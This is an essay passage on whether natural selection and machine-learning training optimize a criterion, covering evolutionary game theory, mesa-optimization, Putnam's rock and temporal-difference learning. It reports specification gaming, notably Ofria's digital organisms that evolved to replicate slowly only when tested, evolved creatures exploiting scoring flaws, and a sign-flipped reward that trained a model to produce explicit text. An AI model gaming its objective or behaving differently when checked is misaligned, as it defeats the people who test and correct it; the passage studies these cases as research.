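The average fitness is o(b − y) + b(y − o) + y(o − b), which is zero whatever the shares are. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three fitnesses are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.04. Fisher's theorem holds, since the changing shares would raise the average at a rate of 0.04 if each colour kept its present fitness. But orange males are becoming less fit as they spread, because the blue males they exploit are becoming rarer and the yellow males that exploit them are becoming more common. Together, the changes in the three fitnesses lower the average at a rate of 0.04, so it stays at zero.

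The shares keep changing. Under the replicator equation, the product o × b × y stays constant in this model because the growth rates of the three shares always add up to zero. Here the product is 0.03, which keeps the population on a closed loop around the point where all three shares are equal. The population repeatedly returns to the same state, so no fixed function of the state can keep rising, as is true of any process that cycles.

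No real lizard population returns to exactly the same state, and with slightly different payoffs the model spirals in towards a stable mixture, with some function rising along the way. Six years of field data can't rule out every such function, but they count against any scale of quality on which selection always replaces a worse colour with a better one, because orange would have to rank above blue, blue above yellow, and yellow above orange.

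### When evolution does optimize

Some condition ought to separate populations that have an objective function, like the one in the flask, from those that don't, like the lizards. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, conclude that optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. In a companion paper, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes, unrelated population dynamical details* (2008), they write fitness as ρ(X, E), where X is an organism's strategy and E is everything outside the organism that affects it, including other organisms. Each established type shapes the environment in which the next mutant competes.

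The feedback is simple enough if one number captures everything about a strategy that determines whether its bearers increase or decline, and a higher number is never a disadvantage in any environment the population might produce. Equivalently, environments can be ranked from worse to better, with the same ranking for every type. The winner is then the type that can survive in the worst environment.

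Plants that compete only for nitrate are an example. Suppose type A needs 3 units of nitrate in the soil to replace its losses and type B needs 2. A population of A grows until it has drawn the nitrate down to 3. B can still grow at that level, so it spreads and draws the nitrate down to 2, and A dies out. A type that needed 1.5 would displace B in turn. Each type has a fixed minimum nitrate level, which we can measure in advance by growing it alone in a pot, and each successful invader has a lower minimum than the type it replaces.

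If the plants also compete for light, and the types that need less nitrate need more light, one number is no longer enough to determine which type wins. A type may win in poor open soil and lose in rich shaded soil. The lizards fail the condition for a similar reason, since an environment full of blue males is good for orange males and bad for yellow ones. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that, according to several studies, evolution rarely optimizes anything at the level of populations or ecosystems, and that ecology naturally makes a type's success depend on how common other types are.

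### Do organisms act as if maximizing fitness?

Biologists who study behaviour often make a different claim, that organisms act as if they were trying to maximize their own fitness. This is easy to confuse with the claim that selection increases average fitness, but the hawk-dove game shows that the two differ. Average fitness falls as hawks spread. Yet once hawks make up half the population, no animal could do better by changing its strategy, so each is maximizing its fitness given the others' strategies. Grafen also distinguishes the two claims. In his 2018 paper, he defends only the idea that natural selection improves fitness and leaves maximization for another occasion.

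Grafen had tried to justify the maximizing claim in an earlier series of papers, the Formal Darwinism project. Birch sets out its main results, which connect changes in gene frequency, as described by the Price equation, with the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. If every organism has the best available strategy, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on and no available alternative that selection would favour. The converse also holds. If all the organisms are equally far from the best strategy, there are again no fitness differences, but a better alternative would spread if it appeared. If they differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness.

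The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that every organism faces the same problem, and that the fitness of a strategy doesn't depend on how common it is. The last assumption excludes the lizards and the hawks. Grafen later extended the proofs to some social behaviour by replacing an organism's own fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on the reproduction of relatives.

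Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish maximization, because they don't show that populations reach and stay at a state where organisms are as fit as they can be. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example of a population settling elsewhere. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are the fittest, because people with no copy lack protection against malaria and people with two copies have anaemia. The population reaches a stable mixture of all three, in which two of the three kinds of people are less fit than they could be.

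Birch adapts another case from Grafen, in which the best type has one copy of each of two versions of a gene, and every organism starts out with that type. If they mate at random, a quarter of their offspring will have two copies of one version, a quarter will have two of the other, and only half will have the best type. So neither optimality nor stability guarantees the other in a population.

Mutation may eventually remove such obstacles. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, set by genetic details, before it reaches a final one where every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do. For the sickle-cell population, the final stop might come with a single gene that protected everyone who carried it. But a population reaches its final stop only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable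 mutations occur, and neither follows from the theory of selection.

Birch suggests giving up on a universal principle and looking for the conditions under which selection maximizes a particular quantity. A biologist who finds a trait that is close to the best available can then infer that something like those conditions probably held in the trait's past. This approach is compatible with the etiological account, which does not require organisms to be optimal. Selection could have favoured pumping even if a better pump was always possible but genetic obstacles kept it from evolving.

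### Natural selection as gradient descent

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have their own reasons to care whether evolution optimizes something. Some of them draw lessons about trained networks from the way evolution shaped animals, and the comparison looks stronger if both processes climb or descend a function. Under certain assumptions, they do:

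1. Fitness is a fixed function of the genome and doesn't change with time or with the rest of the population.
2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are extremely small.
5. The population alternates between one parent and two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of the two survives. The fitter it is, the better its chance.
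6. Organisms don't exchange genes.

Suppose a genome consists of two numbers, which give its position on a map where height represents fitness. The ground slopes up to the north, and mutants appear equally often to the north, south, east and west. Those to the north survive 51 percent of the time, those to the south 49 percent, and the others 50 percent. Of every 1,000 mutants that survive, about 255 will be to the north, 245 to the south, and 250 each to the east and west. The east and west steps cancel out, leaving a net movement of ten steps north. On average, the population moves straight up the slope, as it would in gradient descent on the negative of fitness. A large population that exchanges genes behaves the same way if it never splits into species and the mutations in circulation don't interfere with each other.

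Some differences also remain under these assumptions. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, the noise comes from computing the slope on a small random batch of examples, so two parameters that respond to the same feature of the data tend to move together. Mutations that are equally likely in every direction have no such pattern. The average step in the evolutionary model also depends on how steep the slope is, in a way that an engineer would normally control separately. One critic adds that the result was inevitable, because if a method can only compare nearby points and has no built-in preference for any direction, only the slope could give its steps a direction.

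The first assumption, that selection has a fixed function to climb, matters most for the regress because whether such a function exists is what we wanted to find out. The derivation shows how selection would behave on a fixed landscape, but it can't be evidence that real populations live on one. The lizards' landscape, for example, changes as their population evolves.

### Is fitness what evolution selects for?

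A well-known argument in alignment starts from the premise that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. But humans use contraception, so a neural network might also pursue something other than what its training selected for. Critics of the premise say that evolution selects for traits rather than for fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

Suppose someone breeds moths for pale wings. She starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for pale wings and 80 of a gene for dark wings. She lets all the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the pale gene leaves 5,400 copies and the dark gene 2,600. Their fitnesses, measured as copies left per original copy, are 45 and 32.5. It would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness, because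 she was breeding for pale wings and the two numbers measure how much she favoured them. The critics argue that birds eating moths in a wood differ from her only in having no plan. Selection favoured dark moths when soot darkened English trees, and pale ones again when the air became cleaner.

Other researchers accept these facts and defend "fitness" as reasonable shorthand. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may find a trick that wins games until its opponents learn to counter it. The trick then starts to lose, although the training has rewarded winning throughout. The critics reply that evolution's reversals are more fundamental, and cite bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection removes it. The antidote is then wasteful too, and after selection has removed it, the toxin becomes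 useful again. But a trick in Go can also lose its usefulness and regain it, so the reversals alone don't show that the criterion has changed.

The critics are right about realized fitness. The figure of 45 comes from counting which moths bred, and selecting for it would be like selecting for "was kept". But "leaves more offspring in this wood than the alternatives do" can be stated before anyone counts, and it stays the same when soot reverses the advantage. "Has dark wings" can also be stated in advance, and is more informative about any particular decade. Both descriptions are causal, and the first is related to the second much as "catches food" is related to "snaps at small dark moving things" in the frog. Neither gives a fixed ranking of moths that holds in every wood.

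The description we choose affects how badly humans seem to have departed from what they were selected for. A man today could father hundreds of children by donating sperm, but almost no men try. This is an enormous failure if we judge by offspring, but hardly one if we judge by the drives that selection actually favoured, such as desire for sex and affection for children, since men still have those drives and their ancestors had no sperm banks. Some defenders of the alignment argument say that it holds under either description, because it requires only that a drive which had one effect in the old environment can have a very different effect in a new one.

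Another doubt is that if the target of evolution is whatever is winning, the target depends on the scale the observer chooses. The most numerous species may be a tiny ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter*, with about 10²⁸ members. Plants, and trees in particular, win by weight, while algae and grasses win by the energy that flows through organisms. Humans come first only on some other scale, such as the energy they control.

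However, selection acts where variants compete to fill the next generation, as when a taller tree shades its shorter neighbours, and not between bacteria and trees as groups. The total weight of the world's trees has no effect on that competition. The choice of scale matters for deciding whether bacteria or trees are the most successful overall, but it doesn't affect which tree gets the light.

The post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* raises the related question of whether selection favours a larger share of the population or more descendants. A commenter points out that in a population of constant size, the two are the same quantity on different scales. If one type leaves three offspring and another leaves two, dividing both numbers by the average doesn't change which is larger. The difference matters when population size changes and a type's advantage depends on crowding.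 A biologist then has to model the crowding as well.

### Predicting the next step

Even where there is no function that selection always increases, it may be possible to say which way selection will push a population next. In the hawk-dove game, anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that hawks will spread while they are below one half and decline while they are above it. Breeders have long made predictions of this kind with a simple formula, the breeder's equation:

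R = h²S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population before selection. Heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that their offspring are expected to inherit, and R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S also equals the covariance between the trait and fitness divided by average fitness, which is the selection term of the Price equation. The formula R = h²S therefore turns that term into a prediction by adding a measurement of heredity.

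Peter and Rosemary Grant tested such predictions on the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. In 1977 a drought killed most of the birds. The finches ate the small, soft seeds first, which left large, hard ones that only birds with deep beaks could crack. Average beak depth was about 9.42 mm before the drought and 9.96 mm among the survivors, so S was 0.54 mm. Heritability, estimated earlier by comparing parents with their offspring, was around 0.8, so the predicted change was about 0.43 mm. The next generation's beaks were about 0.4 mm, or roughly 4 percent, deeper than the average before the drought.

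In the mid-1980s, after exceptionally heavy rains had changed the island's plants, small seeds were plentiful and large ones scarce, so selection now favoured smaller beaks. In a 1995 paper, the Grants found that the predicted and observed changes agreed well for both episodes.

S measures who survived, so the breeder's equation alone predicts the offspring but not the survivors. Predicting the survivors also requires knowing which seeds will run out and which beaks can open the rest, and a biologist can establish both before any bird dies. "Selection favours deep beaks" was correct in 1977 and wrong by 1985, while "selection favours beaks that can efficiently open the seeds that are left" gave the right direction both times. "Selection favours whatever survives" fits either result, so no one could have used it to predict which would occur.

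## Does a written loss function give training a criterion that natural selection lacks?

The biologists on Daphne Major had to study seeds and beaks to work out what selection would favour. An engineer training a neural network seems to have an easier job, because she can read the loss function. If the loss is the criterion of training, the regress stops there, at least for machines.

The classifier that labels photographs as cats or dogs shows how strong this case is. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The engineer chose this loss before training, so she couldn't have copied it from the outcome. The program applies the loss at every training step, and the slope of the loss determines how each parameter changes. The loss is also defined for photographs outside the training set. If the network gives a new photograph of a cat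 a 25 percent chance of being a cat, the loss is about 1.39, whether or not anyone trains on that photograph.

She can also edit the loss and say in advance what will change. Suppose some photographs are too blurred to tell apart, and 60 percent of them show cats. The average loss on them is lowest when the network gives each one a 60 percent chance of being a cat. If the engineer decides that mistaking a dog for a cat is three times as bad as the reverse, she can multiply the loss on dog photographs by 3. With p as the probability of "cat", the average becomes

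−0.6 log p − 3 × 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2) = 1/3. A network that trains well on the new loss will therefore call the same blurred photographs dogs. Editing K, the function that gives 1 to whatever the process kept, would change nothing, because K played no part in the process.

Natural selection has no line of code that anyone could edit this way, and some alignment researchers have concluded that training has a criterion in a sense that evolution does not.

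### Optimizers that contain an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds this feature into an influential definition. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on a system's internal process rather than on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did that by comparing possible caps. Training algorithms count as optimizers because they search through possible parameters for ones that do well on the loss.

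Hubinger and colleagues also treat evolution as an optimizer that, to a first approximation, selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. In a footnote they add that the real situation is more complicated and that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They also say that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

One critic has argued that evolution fails the 2019 definition. A training program contains its loss, but nothing in an ecosystem represents fitness. Evolution is also just the change in the population, with no separate system doing the optimizing as a designer does for a bottle cap. And since what selection favours depends on which organisms are already there, some populations change in cycles. The critic concluded that these differences call for care when people use evolution as a model for machine learning, and that they suggest the definition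 doesn't group together the things that belong together.

### Does the program need to compute the loss?

Another researcher replied that representing the loss explicitly makes no difference to the result. Suppose one program calculates the loss and updates the parameters, while a chip makes exactly the same updates without calculating the loss. Both will produce the same network. It would be odd if the two copies had different targets because one machine calculated a number that the other did not.

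Ordinary gradient descent is more like that chip than it may seem. The two-parameter run discussed earlier had the loss L(θ) = ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²), but each step needed only the slope, (θ₁, 4θ₂). The run would have gone the same way if nobody had calculated the loss, which fell from 4 to 1.125 and then to 0.5. An engineer could delete L from the program and keep two instructions, "subtract ηθ₁ from θ₁" and "subtract 4ηθ₂ from θ₂". So the strong case for a written loss requires only that the slope drives the updates, not that the program calculates the loss.

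The researcher's own example is one line of Python:

`y *= 1.5 - x*y*y/2`

This multiplies y by 1.5 − xy²/2 and stores the result as the new y. Repeating the line usually brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4, the answer is 0.5, and a start at 0.3 gives:

| Repetitions | y | \|x − 1/y²\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.4698 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.4973 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.49998 | 0.0003 |

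The last column is an objective function that the line makes small, although it appears nowhere in the code. The connection comes from Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function f equals zero, which repeatedly replaces y with y − f(y)/f′(y), where f′ is the slope of f. *Fast Inverse SquareRoot* applies it to f(y) = 1/y² − x, whose slope is −2/y³. Substituting these gives

y + (1/y² − x)y³/2 = y(1.5 − xy²/2),

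which is the line of Python. Yee, in *Inverse Square Root*, observes that the number of correct digits doubles with each repetition, and that there are several ways to arrange the formula. Someone who insisted on an explicit objective would have to say which arrangements contain one.

A reader who had never heard of Newton's method could still work out from the line where y settles. The value of y stops changing if the multiplier is 1, which requires xy² = 1, or if y is 0. But near 0 the multiplier is about 1.5, so y moves away from 0. This takes a little algebra and covers every positive x, including values nobody has tried.

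The same algebra shows where the description fails. With x = 4, starting at y = 1 leads to −0.5, which makes |x − 1/y²| zero but isn't 1/√x. If y starts at √1.25, or about 1.118, it alternates forever between that number and its negative. Also, |x − 1/y²| isn't the only function with its minimum in the right place, and (xy² − 1)² would work as well. We can therefore learn more from the code about where the process is heading than about which function it is minimizing. But the code is enough to rule out the post-hoc loss P, whose minimum was the place where the engineer ran out of money, because the two instructions for θ₁ and θ₂ show that the parameters stop changing only at (0, 0).

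### The inspection test

The same researcher proposed a looser requirement than explicit representation: it should be fairly easy to deduce the objective by inspecting the mechanism of the process, without simulating the whole run. This requirement is close to the condition that ruled out "whatever this run outputs" for the Olmo model, but it adds that the criterion has to come from the mechanism.

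He guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had required an explicit objective for a similar reason, to exclude post-hoc objectives that would make every rock count as an optimizer. Their paper gives the guess some support. It notes that even a bottle cap has a trivial objective, equal to 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and dismisses this as neither interesting nor useful. However, the remark comes from a discussion of objectives inferred from behaviour, and the paper doesn't give it as the reason for requiring an explicit objective.

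The inspection test is looser than the definition. It rules out the exact spot where a rolling rock came to rest as a criterion, because finding the spot means following the rock all the way down. But it allows "lower height", since anyone who knows about gravity and friction can tell that the rock will tend to end up lower than it began. To exclude rocks altogether, we would also need the 2019 requirement of an internal search. We don't have to exclude them to address the regress, because a rock rolling downhill keeps and copies no variants, so it isn't a selection process and has no criterion to pass on to a product.

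Natural selection does fairly well on the test, since someone who understands heredity, beaks and seeds can predict which finches will become more common without replaying their history. We can't find a single ranking of birds that holds in every year by inspection, but we can't always find a ranking of this kind in machine learning that way either.

The example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, led the critic to conclude that the requirement of an explicit internal representation needed revision. As with the tricks in Go, the best way to play keeps changing while the objective stays the same, and one can equally say that the objective of evolution is always fitness. The critic granted that AlphaZero's training should count as optimization on any reasonable definition, and that similar training on a different game could get stuck in a loop. He still drew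 one distinction, which was that the program contains the conditions that define checkmate, so someone could change what training favours by changing particular bits. The nearest equivalent for evolution would be to change the environment, which contains no such representation.

The remaining difference, which matters in practice, is that people can find and alter a criterion more easily when it is written as a loss function. An engineer who wants stalemate to count as a win can change a line of code, while a biologist who wants to favour shallow beaks has to change what grows on an island. But both change which variants do better, and both can predict the direction of the change if they understand the mechanism. The difference therefore doesn't imply that only the engineer's process has a criterion.

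A written loss also doesn't guarantee an objective function for the whole process. Generative adversarial networks consist of two networks that train against each other, one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. A toy version has two numbers, a and b. One program adjusts a to make the product ab small, and another adjusts b to make it large. If each follows its own slope continuously, then

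da/dt = −b and db/dt = a,

so a² + b² never changes, and the pair moves round a circle. Each program has a written loss that drives its updates at every moment, yet no fixed function of a and b falls all the way round. Real networks of this kind sometimes show something similar. One produces a single convincing image until the other learns to reject it, then switches to another image, and eventually returns to where it began.

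### Evolution with and without a fitness function

Comparisons between evolution and training tend to merge two questions, whether changes are random or calculated and whether the process has a written objective. Evolutionary computation, in which researchers run evolution inside a computer, lets us separate them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to set it up. Researchers can write a fitness function and have the program breed from the highest scorers, or they can leave the function out and let digital organisms compete for processor time or memory.

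| | Written objective | No written objective |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated changes | The cat-and-dog classifier | The line that finds 1/√x |
| Random changes | Programs bred with a fitness function | Programs competing for memory; natural selection |

In 1994 Karl Sims used a fitness function to evolve virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds and hoped to see walking or crawling. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to go farther. Sims then let each creature settle before scoring its movement, so falling over no longer helped. The mutations were random, but the selection criterion was as explicit as any loss function. "Average speed" also explains the results better than "walking" or "whatever survived", because it describes what the tall creatures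 were good at.

Peter Krcah's attempt to breed jumping creatures shows that an engineer can predict only some effects of changing a scoring function. He first scored creatures by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. He could deduce from the new function that a motionless tower would score badly, since its lowest block stays where it is, but not which bodies would replace the towers. Some of the new creatures consisted of a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

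Lehman and colleagues explain that a program can surprise the person who wrote it because, for many programs, nobody can find out the result without running them. The inspection test allows for this because it requires us to identify the objective, not predict the result. Krcah could be surprised because he knew what his function rewarded but didn't know what would score well on it. If the criterion had been "whatever survives", no creature could have met it in an unexpected way.

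Tierra, a system of self-copying computer programs built by the biologist Thomas Ray, has no written loss function. Ray writes in *Tierra* that the only clearly defined fitness criterion is the one found in nature, the ability to replicate. In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the programs compete for processor time, which plays the role of energy, and for memory, which plays the role of material. Some of the new types that arise exploit other programs. According to an article in the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" shares out processor time uniformly, and a "reaper" removes the oldest programs or the ones that have made the most errors.

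These rules don't specify which programs are good, but a reader can deduce a good deal from them. If copying time is proportional to length and programs get equal shares of processor time, a program of 40 instructions would make two copies while the ancestor made one, so shorter programs should spread as long as they still work. If the time slicer instead gave out time in proportion to length, this advantage would disappear. Someone could make both predictions before starting the system. They become less reliable once programs exploit each other, because a program's success then depends on which other programs are in memory. *Creativity in Evolution* makes a similar distinction. With a fitness function imposed from outside, a population moves to a fixed peak and generally stays there, but systems in which one population's success depends on another's are less determinate.

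A written rule can also mislead if it is only part of the mechanism. Charles Ofria, studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, tried to stop them from getting better at replicating. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. The process therefore selected for organisms that replicated slowly during the test and fast everywhere else, although someone who read only the test would have said that it selected against fast replication. Ofria eventually fixed this by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than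 its ancestors. The inspection test therefore has to cover everything that decides which variants stay and multiply, not only the line the programmer thinks of as the criterion.

### Does a chip compute a loss only under an interpretation?

Inspecting a mechanism helps only if there is a fact about what it does. A chip contains voltages, and somebody has to interpret them as numbers before we can say that the chip calculates a loss or its slope. If any interpretation is as good as any other, the triviality objection applies to the hardware too.

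Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) explains the argument using an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside radiation keeps altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ to s₇ be the ranges of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes. If we define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock has gone through the sequence abababa, which matches the automaton's ABABABA. By the same method, we could let s₁ stand for 4, s₂ for 1.125 and s₃ for 0.5, and claim that the rock has computed the loss L for the two-parameter run.

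Like K, these definitions are lists of what happened. Chalmers objects that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. If a system implements the automaton, then whenever it is in a state that stands for A, however it got there, it must go into a state that stands for B. A small change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 might have sent it into a state on neither list. An automaton's rule may also cover states that never came up during the run, and Putnam's construction doesn't match these with anything in the rock. Chalmers doesn't object that the definitions are unnatural, because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

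Chalmers then shows that this reply is not sufficient as it stands. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states can be matched to the states that the automaton goes through, and each new dial setting provides another sequence to match to states that haven't come up. Such an object meets all the conditions for implementing every automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs makes the conditions harder to meet, but an object with a dial and a record of all its past inputs still meets them if it gives the right outputs. By this standard, a device that always outputs zero could implement a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

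His solution is to require the parts to match as well. The state of the abstract machine becomes a list of components, each component corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules have to hold for every combination of components. A chip that calculates L can meet this requirement. One region of its memory holds θ₁, another holds θ₂ and a third holds the answer. If the first two contain 2 and 1, the answer is 4. Changing θ₁ to 3 makes the answer 6.5, while changing θ₂ to 2 instead makes it 10. Putnam's construction doesn't divide the rock into regions that depend on each other in this way.

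The chip also differs from the rock in how its interpretation is produced. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, points out that the rule for converting a chip's voltages into bits is fixed before any program runs and is the same for every program. To interpret the rock, one must already know the steps of the computation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that a list of whole numbers would serve as well as a rock, with 1 standing for the first step and 2 for the second, so the mapping just lists the steps. Like K, Putnam's interpretation therefore fails the inspection test because nobody can find out what it is without carrying out the whole process.

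Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same series of steps as a given program running on a given input, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. He concludes that a system's functional organization cannot explain feelings and visual experiences. Perhaps it is strange for a person's experience at some moment to depend on events that never took place, but a training criterion has to depend on such events. The claim that training favours a low loss is already a claim about how training would have changed other parameters.

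An engineer still has some freedom of interpretation. She could read every high voltage as 0 and every low voltage as 1, or call the number in the third region a reward of −4 instead of a loss of 4. But the new names wouldn't change where the parameters go. The updates would still move them towards (0, 0), and a classifier would still get better at recognizing cats.

### When the code and the intention differ

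The names people give to numbers matter even less when those names are wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. His simulation gave good scores to controllers that put little mechanical stress on the aircraft and its pilot. But numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so some controllers that applied an enormous force received perfect scores, as if they had applied none. The computer's arithmetic matched ordinary arithmetic only up to a limit, rather like Kripke's quus. We can argue about which operation the computer was supposed to perform, but the number it produced determined which controllers had offspring.

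A more disturbing case comes from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted a language model to continue a piece of text in a particular style, for example with positive sentiment. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. They then trained the language model to obtain a high value of

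R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the opening text, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The probability of y is π(y|x) under the model in training and ρ(y|x) under the original model. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward for continuations that have become much more likely than they were, which keeps the model's output close to natural language. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.

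The best policy for this reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r/β). Suppose β is 1 and two continuations, equally likely at the start, have scores of 1 and −1. After ideal training, the model would produce the higher-scoring one e² (about 7.4) times as often as the other.

While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, presumably because the model would have gained by moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the KL term kept its original sign and the model in effect trained on −r − β log(π/ρ). In the example, it would prefer the lower-scoring continuation by 7.4 to 1. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when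 the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

Everyone involved intended the model to please the people who rated it, but the code selected for the opposite. A careful reader of the code could have discovered this before the run began. The engineer's purposes therefore determine what training selects for only if they affect the program that runs, just as Granny's love of scent didn't matter if her eye always went to the orange zinnias.

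A published formula has no more authority than an intention, because it can differ from the loss that the code computes. Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the reward model's loss is missing a minus sign. Minimizing the loss as written would teach the reward model to give its lowest score to the continuation that people liked best. The code presumably had the sign right, since people preferred the resulting language model's continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

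Even when the code is correct, reading it may not reveal much about what training favours. R depends on r, which is the output of a large neural network rather than a formula someone wrote. It's easy to apply, because scoring a text means running the network once, but nobody can simply read the network's preferences from its weights. Those preferences can also change without any change to the code that trains a language model on the scores. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that a leading reward model reversed its preferences in seven domains after further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs, all from one other domain. To find out what training selects for, an engineer has to try the reward model on examples, much as a biologist tests which beaks can open which seeds.

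## When does training select for something other than its written loss?

The reversed sign in OpenAI's experiment was a mistake, but training can also depart from its written loss when the code works as the engineer intended. The question is then whether training has no fixed criterion or has one other than the line of code labelled "loss".

### Updates that follow no slope

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does instead of showing it correct answers. Many of its methods estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, or state. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, improves each estimate by comparing it with the estimate for the next state.

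Consider a game with two states. The first pays a reward of r₁ and leads to the second, which pays r₂ and ends the game. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The right value for the second state is therefore r₂, and for the first it is r₁ + γr₂. If the current estimates are θ₁ and θ₂, the program moves θ₁ towards r₁ + γθ₂ and θ₂ towards r₂. If it updates each state half the time, the mean updates are:

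θ₁: ½(r₁ + γθ₂ − θ₁)
θ₂: ½(r₂ − θ₂)

No function has these as its slopes. If one did, the rate at which the first changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which the second changes with θ₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. But the first rate is γ/2 and the second is 0. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) gives the general argument, in which the average update is a matrix multiplied by the distance from the solution, and the matrix need not be symmetric.

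The estimates still converge to the right values. Let r₁ = 1, r₂ = 2 and γ = 0.9. The right values are then 2.8 and 2. Starting from zero, the estimates move to (0.5, 1) after one mean update, (1.2, 1.5) after two, and about (2.78, 2.00) after ten. The estimate θ₂ approaches 2 whatever θ₁ is, and once θ₂ is close to 2, θ₁ approaches 2.8.

To reduce the gap between the first estimate, θ₁, and its target, r₁ + γθ₂, the temporal-difference update moves only θ₁. Gradient descent on the squared gap, ½(r₁ + γθ₂ − θ₁)², would move both estimates, raising one and lowering the other. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out that we can still read each update as a step down a loss if we hold the target fixed at its current value. But the target changes after every step, so the next step is down a different loss.

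A fixed function does fall throughout, however. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two estimates, half their squared distance from the right values falls at a rate of

½(e₁² − γe₁e₂ + e₂²),

which is positive unless both errors are zero. The theorem of Shoji and colleagues can therefore turn the run into natural gradient descent on this distance. Unlike the distance to the place where the engineer ran out of money, this one isn't post hoc, because anyone who knows the rewards and the discount can work out the right values before the run starts. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) states a general condition on the derivatives of the updates. When the condition holds and the steps are small enough, the expected update always brings the parameters closer to a fixed point.

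The condition can fail when several estimates share a parameter. Suppose that all rewards are zero and that the program estimates the value of the first state as θ and the second as 2θ, so the correct θ is 0. If training updates only the first state, it moves θ towards γ × 2θ, which is 1.8θ when γ is 0.9. If θ starts at 1, it moves towards 1.8, but the target rises with it, so θ grows without limit. If training updates the second state equally often, θ settles at 0, because each update to the second state lowers θ five times as much as an update to the first raises it.

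*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes later methods that avoid the problem by following the slope of an explicit objective. Mathematicians proved in 1988 that the original method converges with a separate estimate for every state, and in 1997 that it converges with linear formulas, but convergence has been harder to prove for neural networks. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that the updates can diverge or oscillate even without sampling noise. It proves that the estimates converge for one idealized kind of two-layer network.

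Temporal-difference learning therefore doesn't follow the slope of any loss, but this doesn't make its criterion arbitrary. We can deduce from the rule itself that it favours accurate estimates in the two-state game, and that it doesn't in the version with one shared parameter and updates from the first state alone. The engineer who called the second program "learning to predict" would therefore have been wrong.

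### A penalty that nobody wrote

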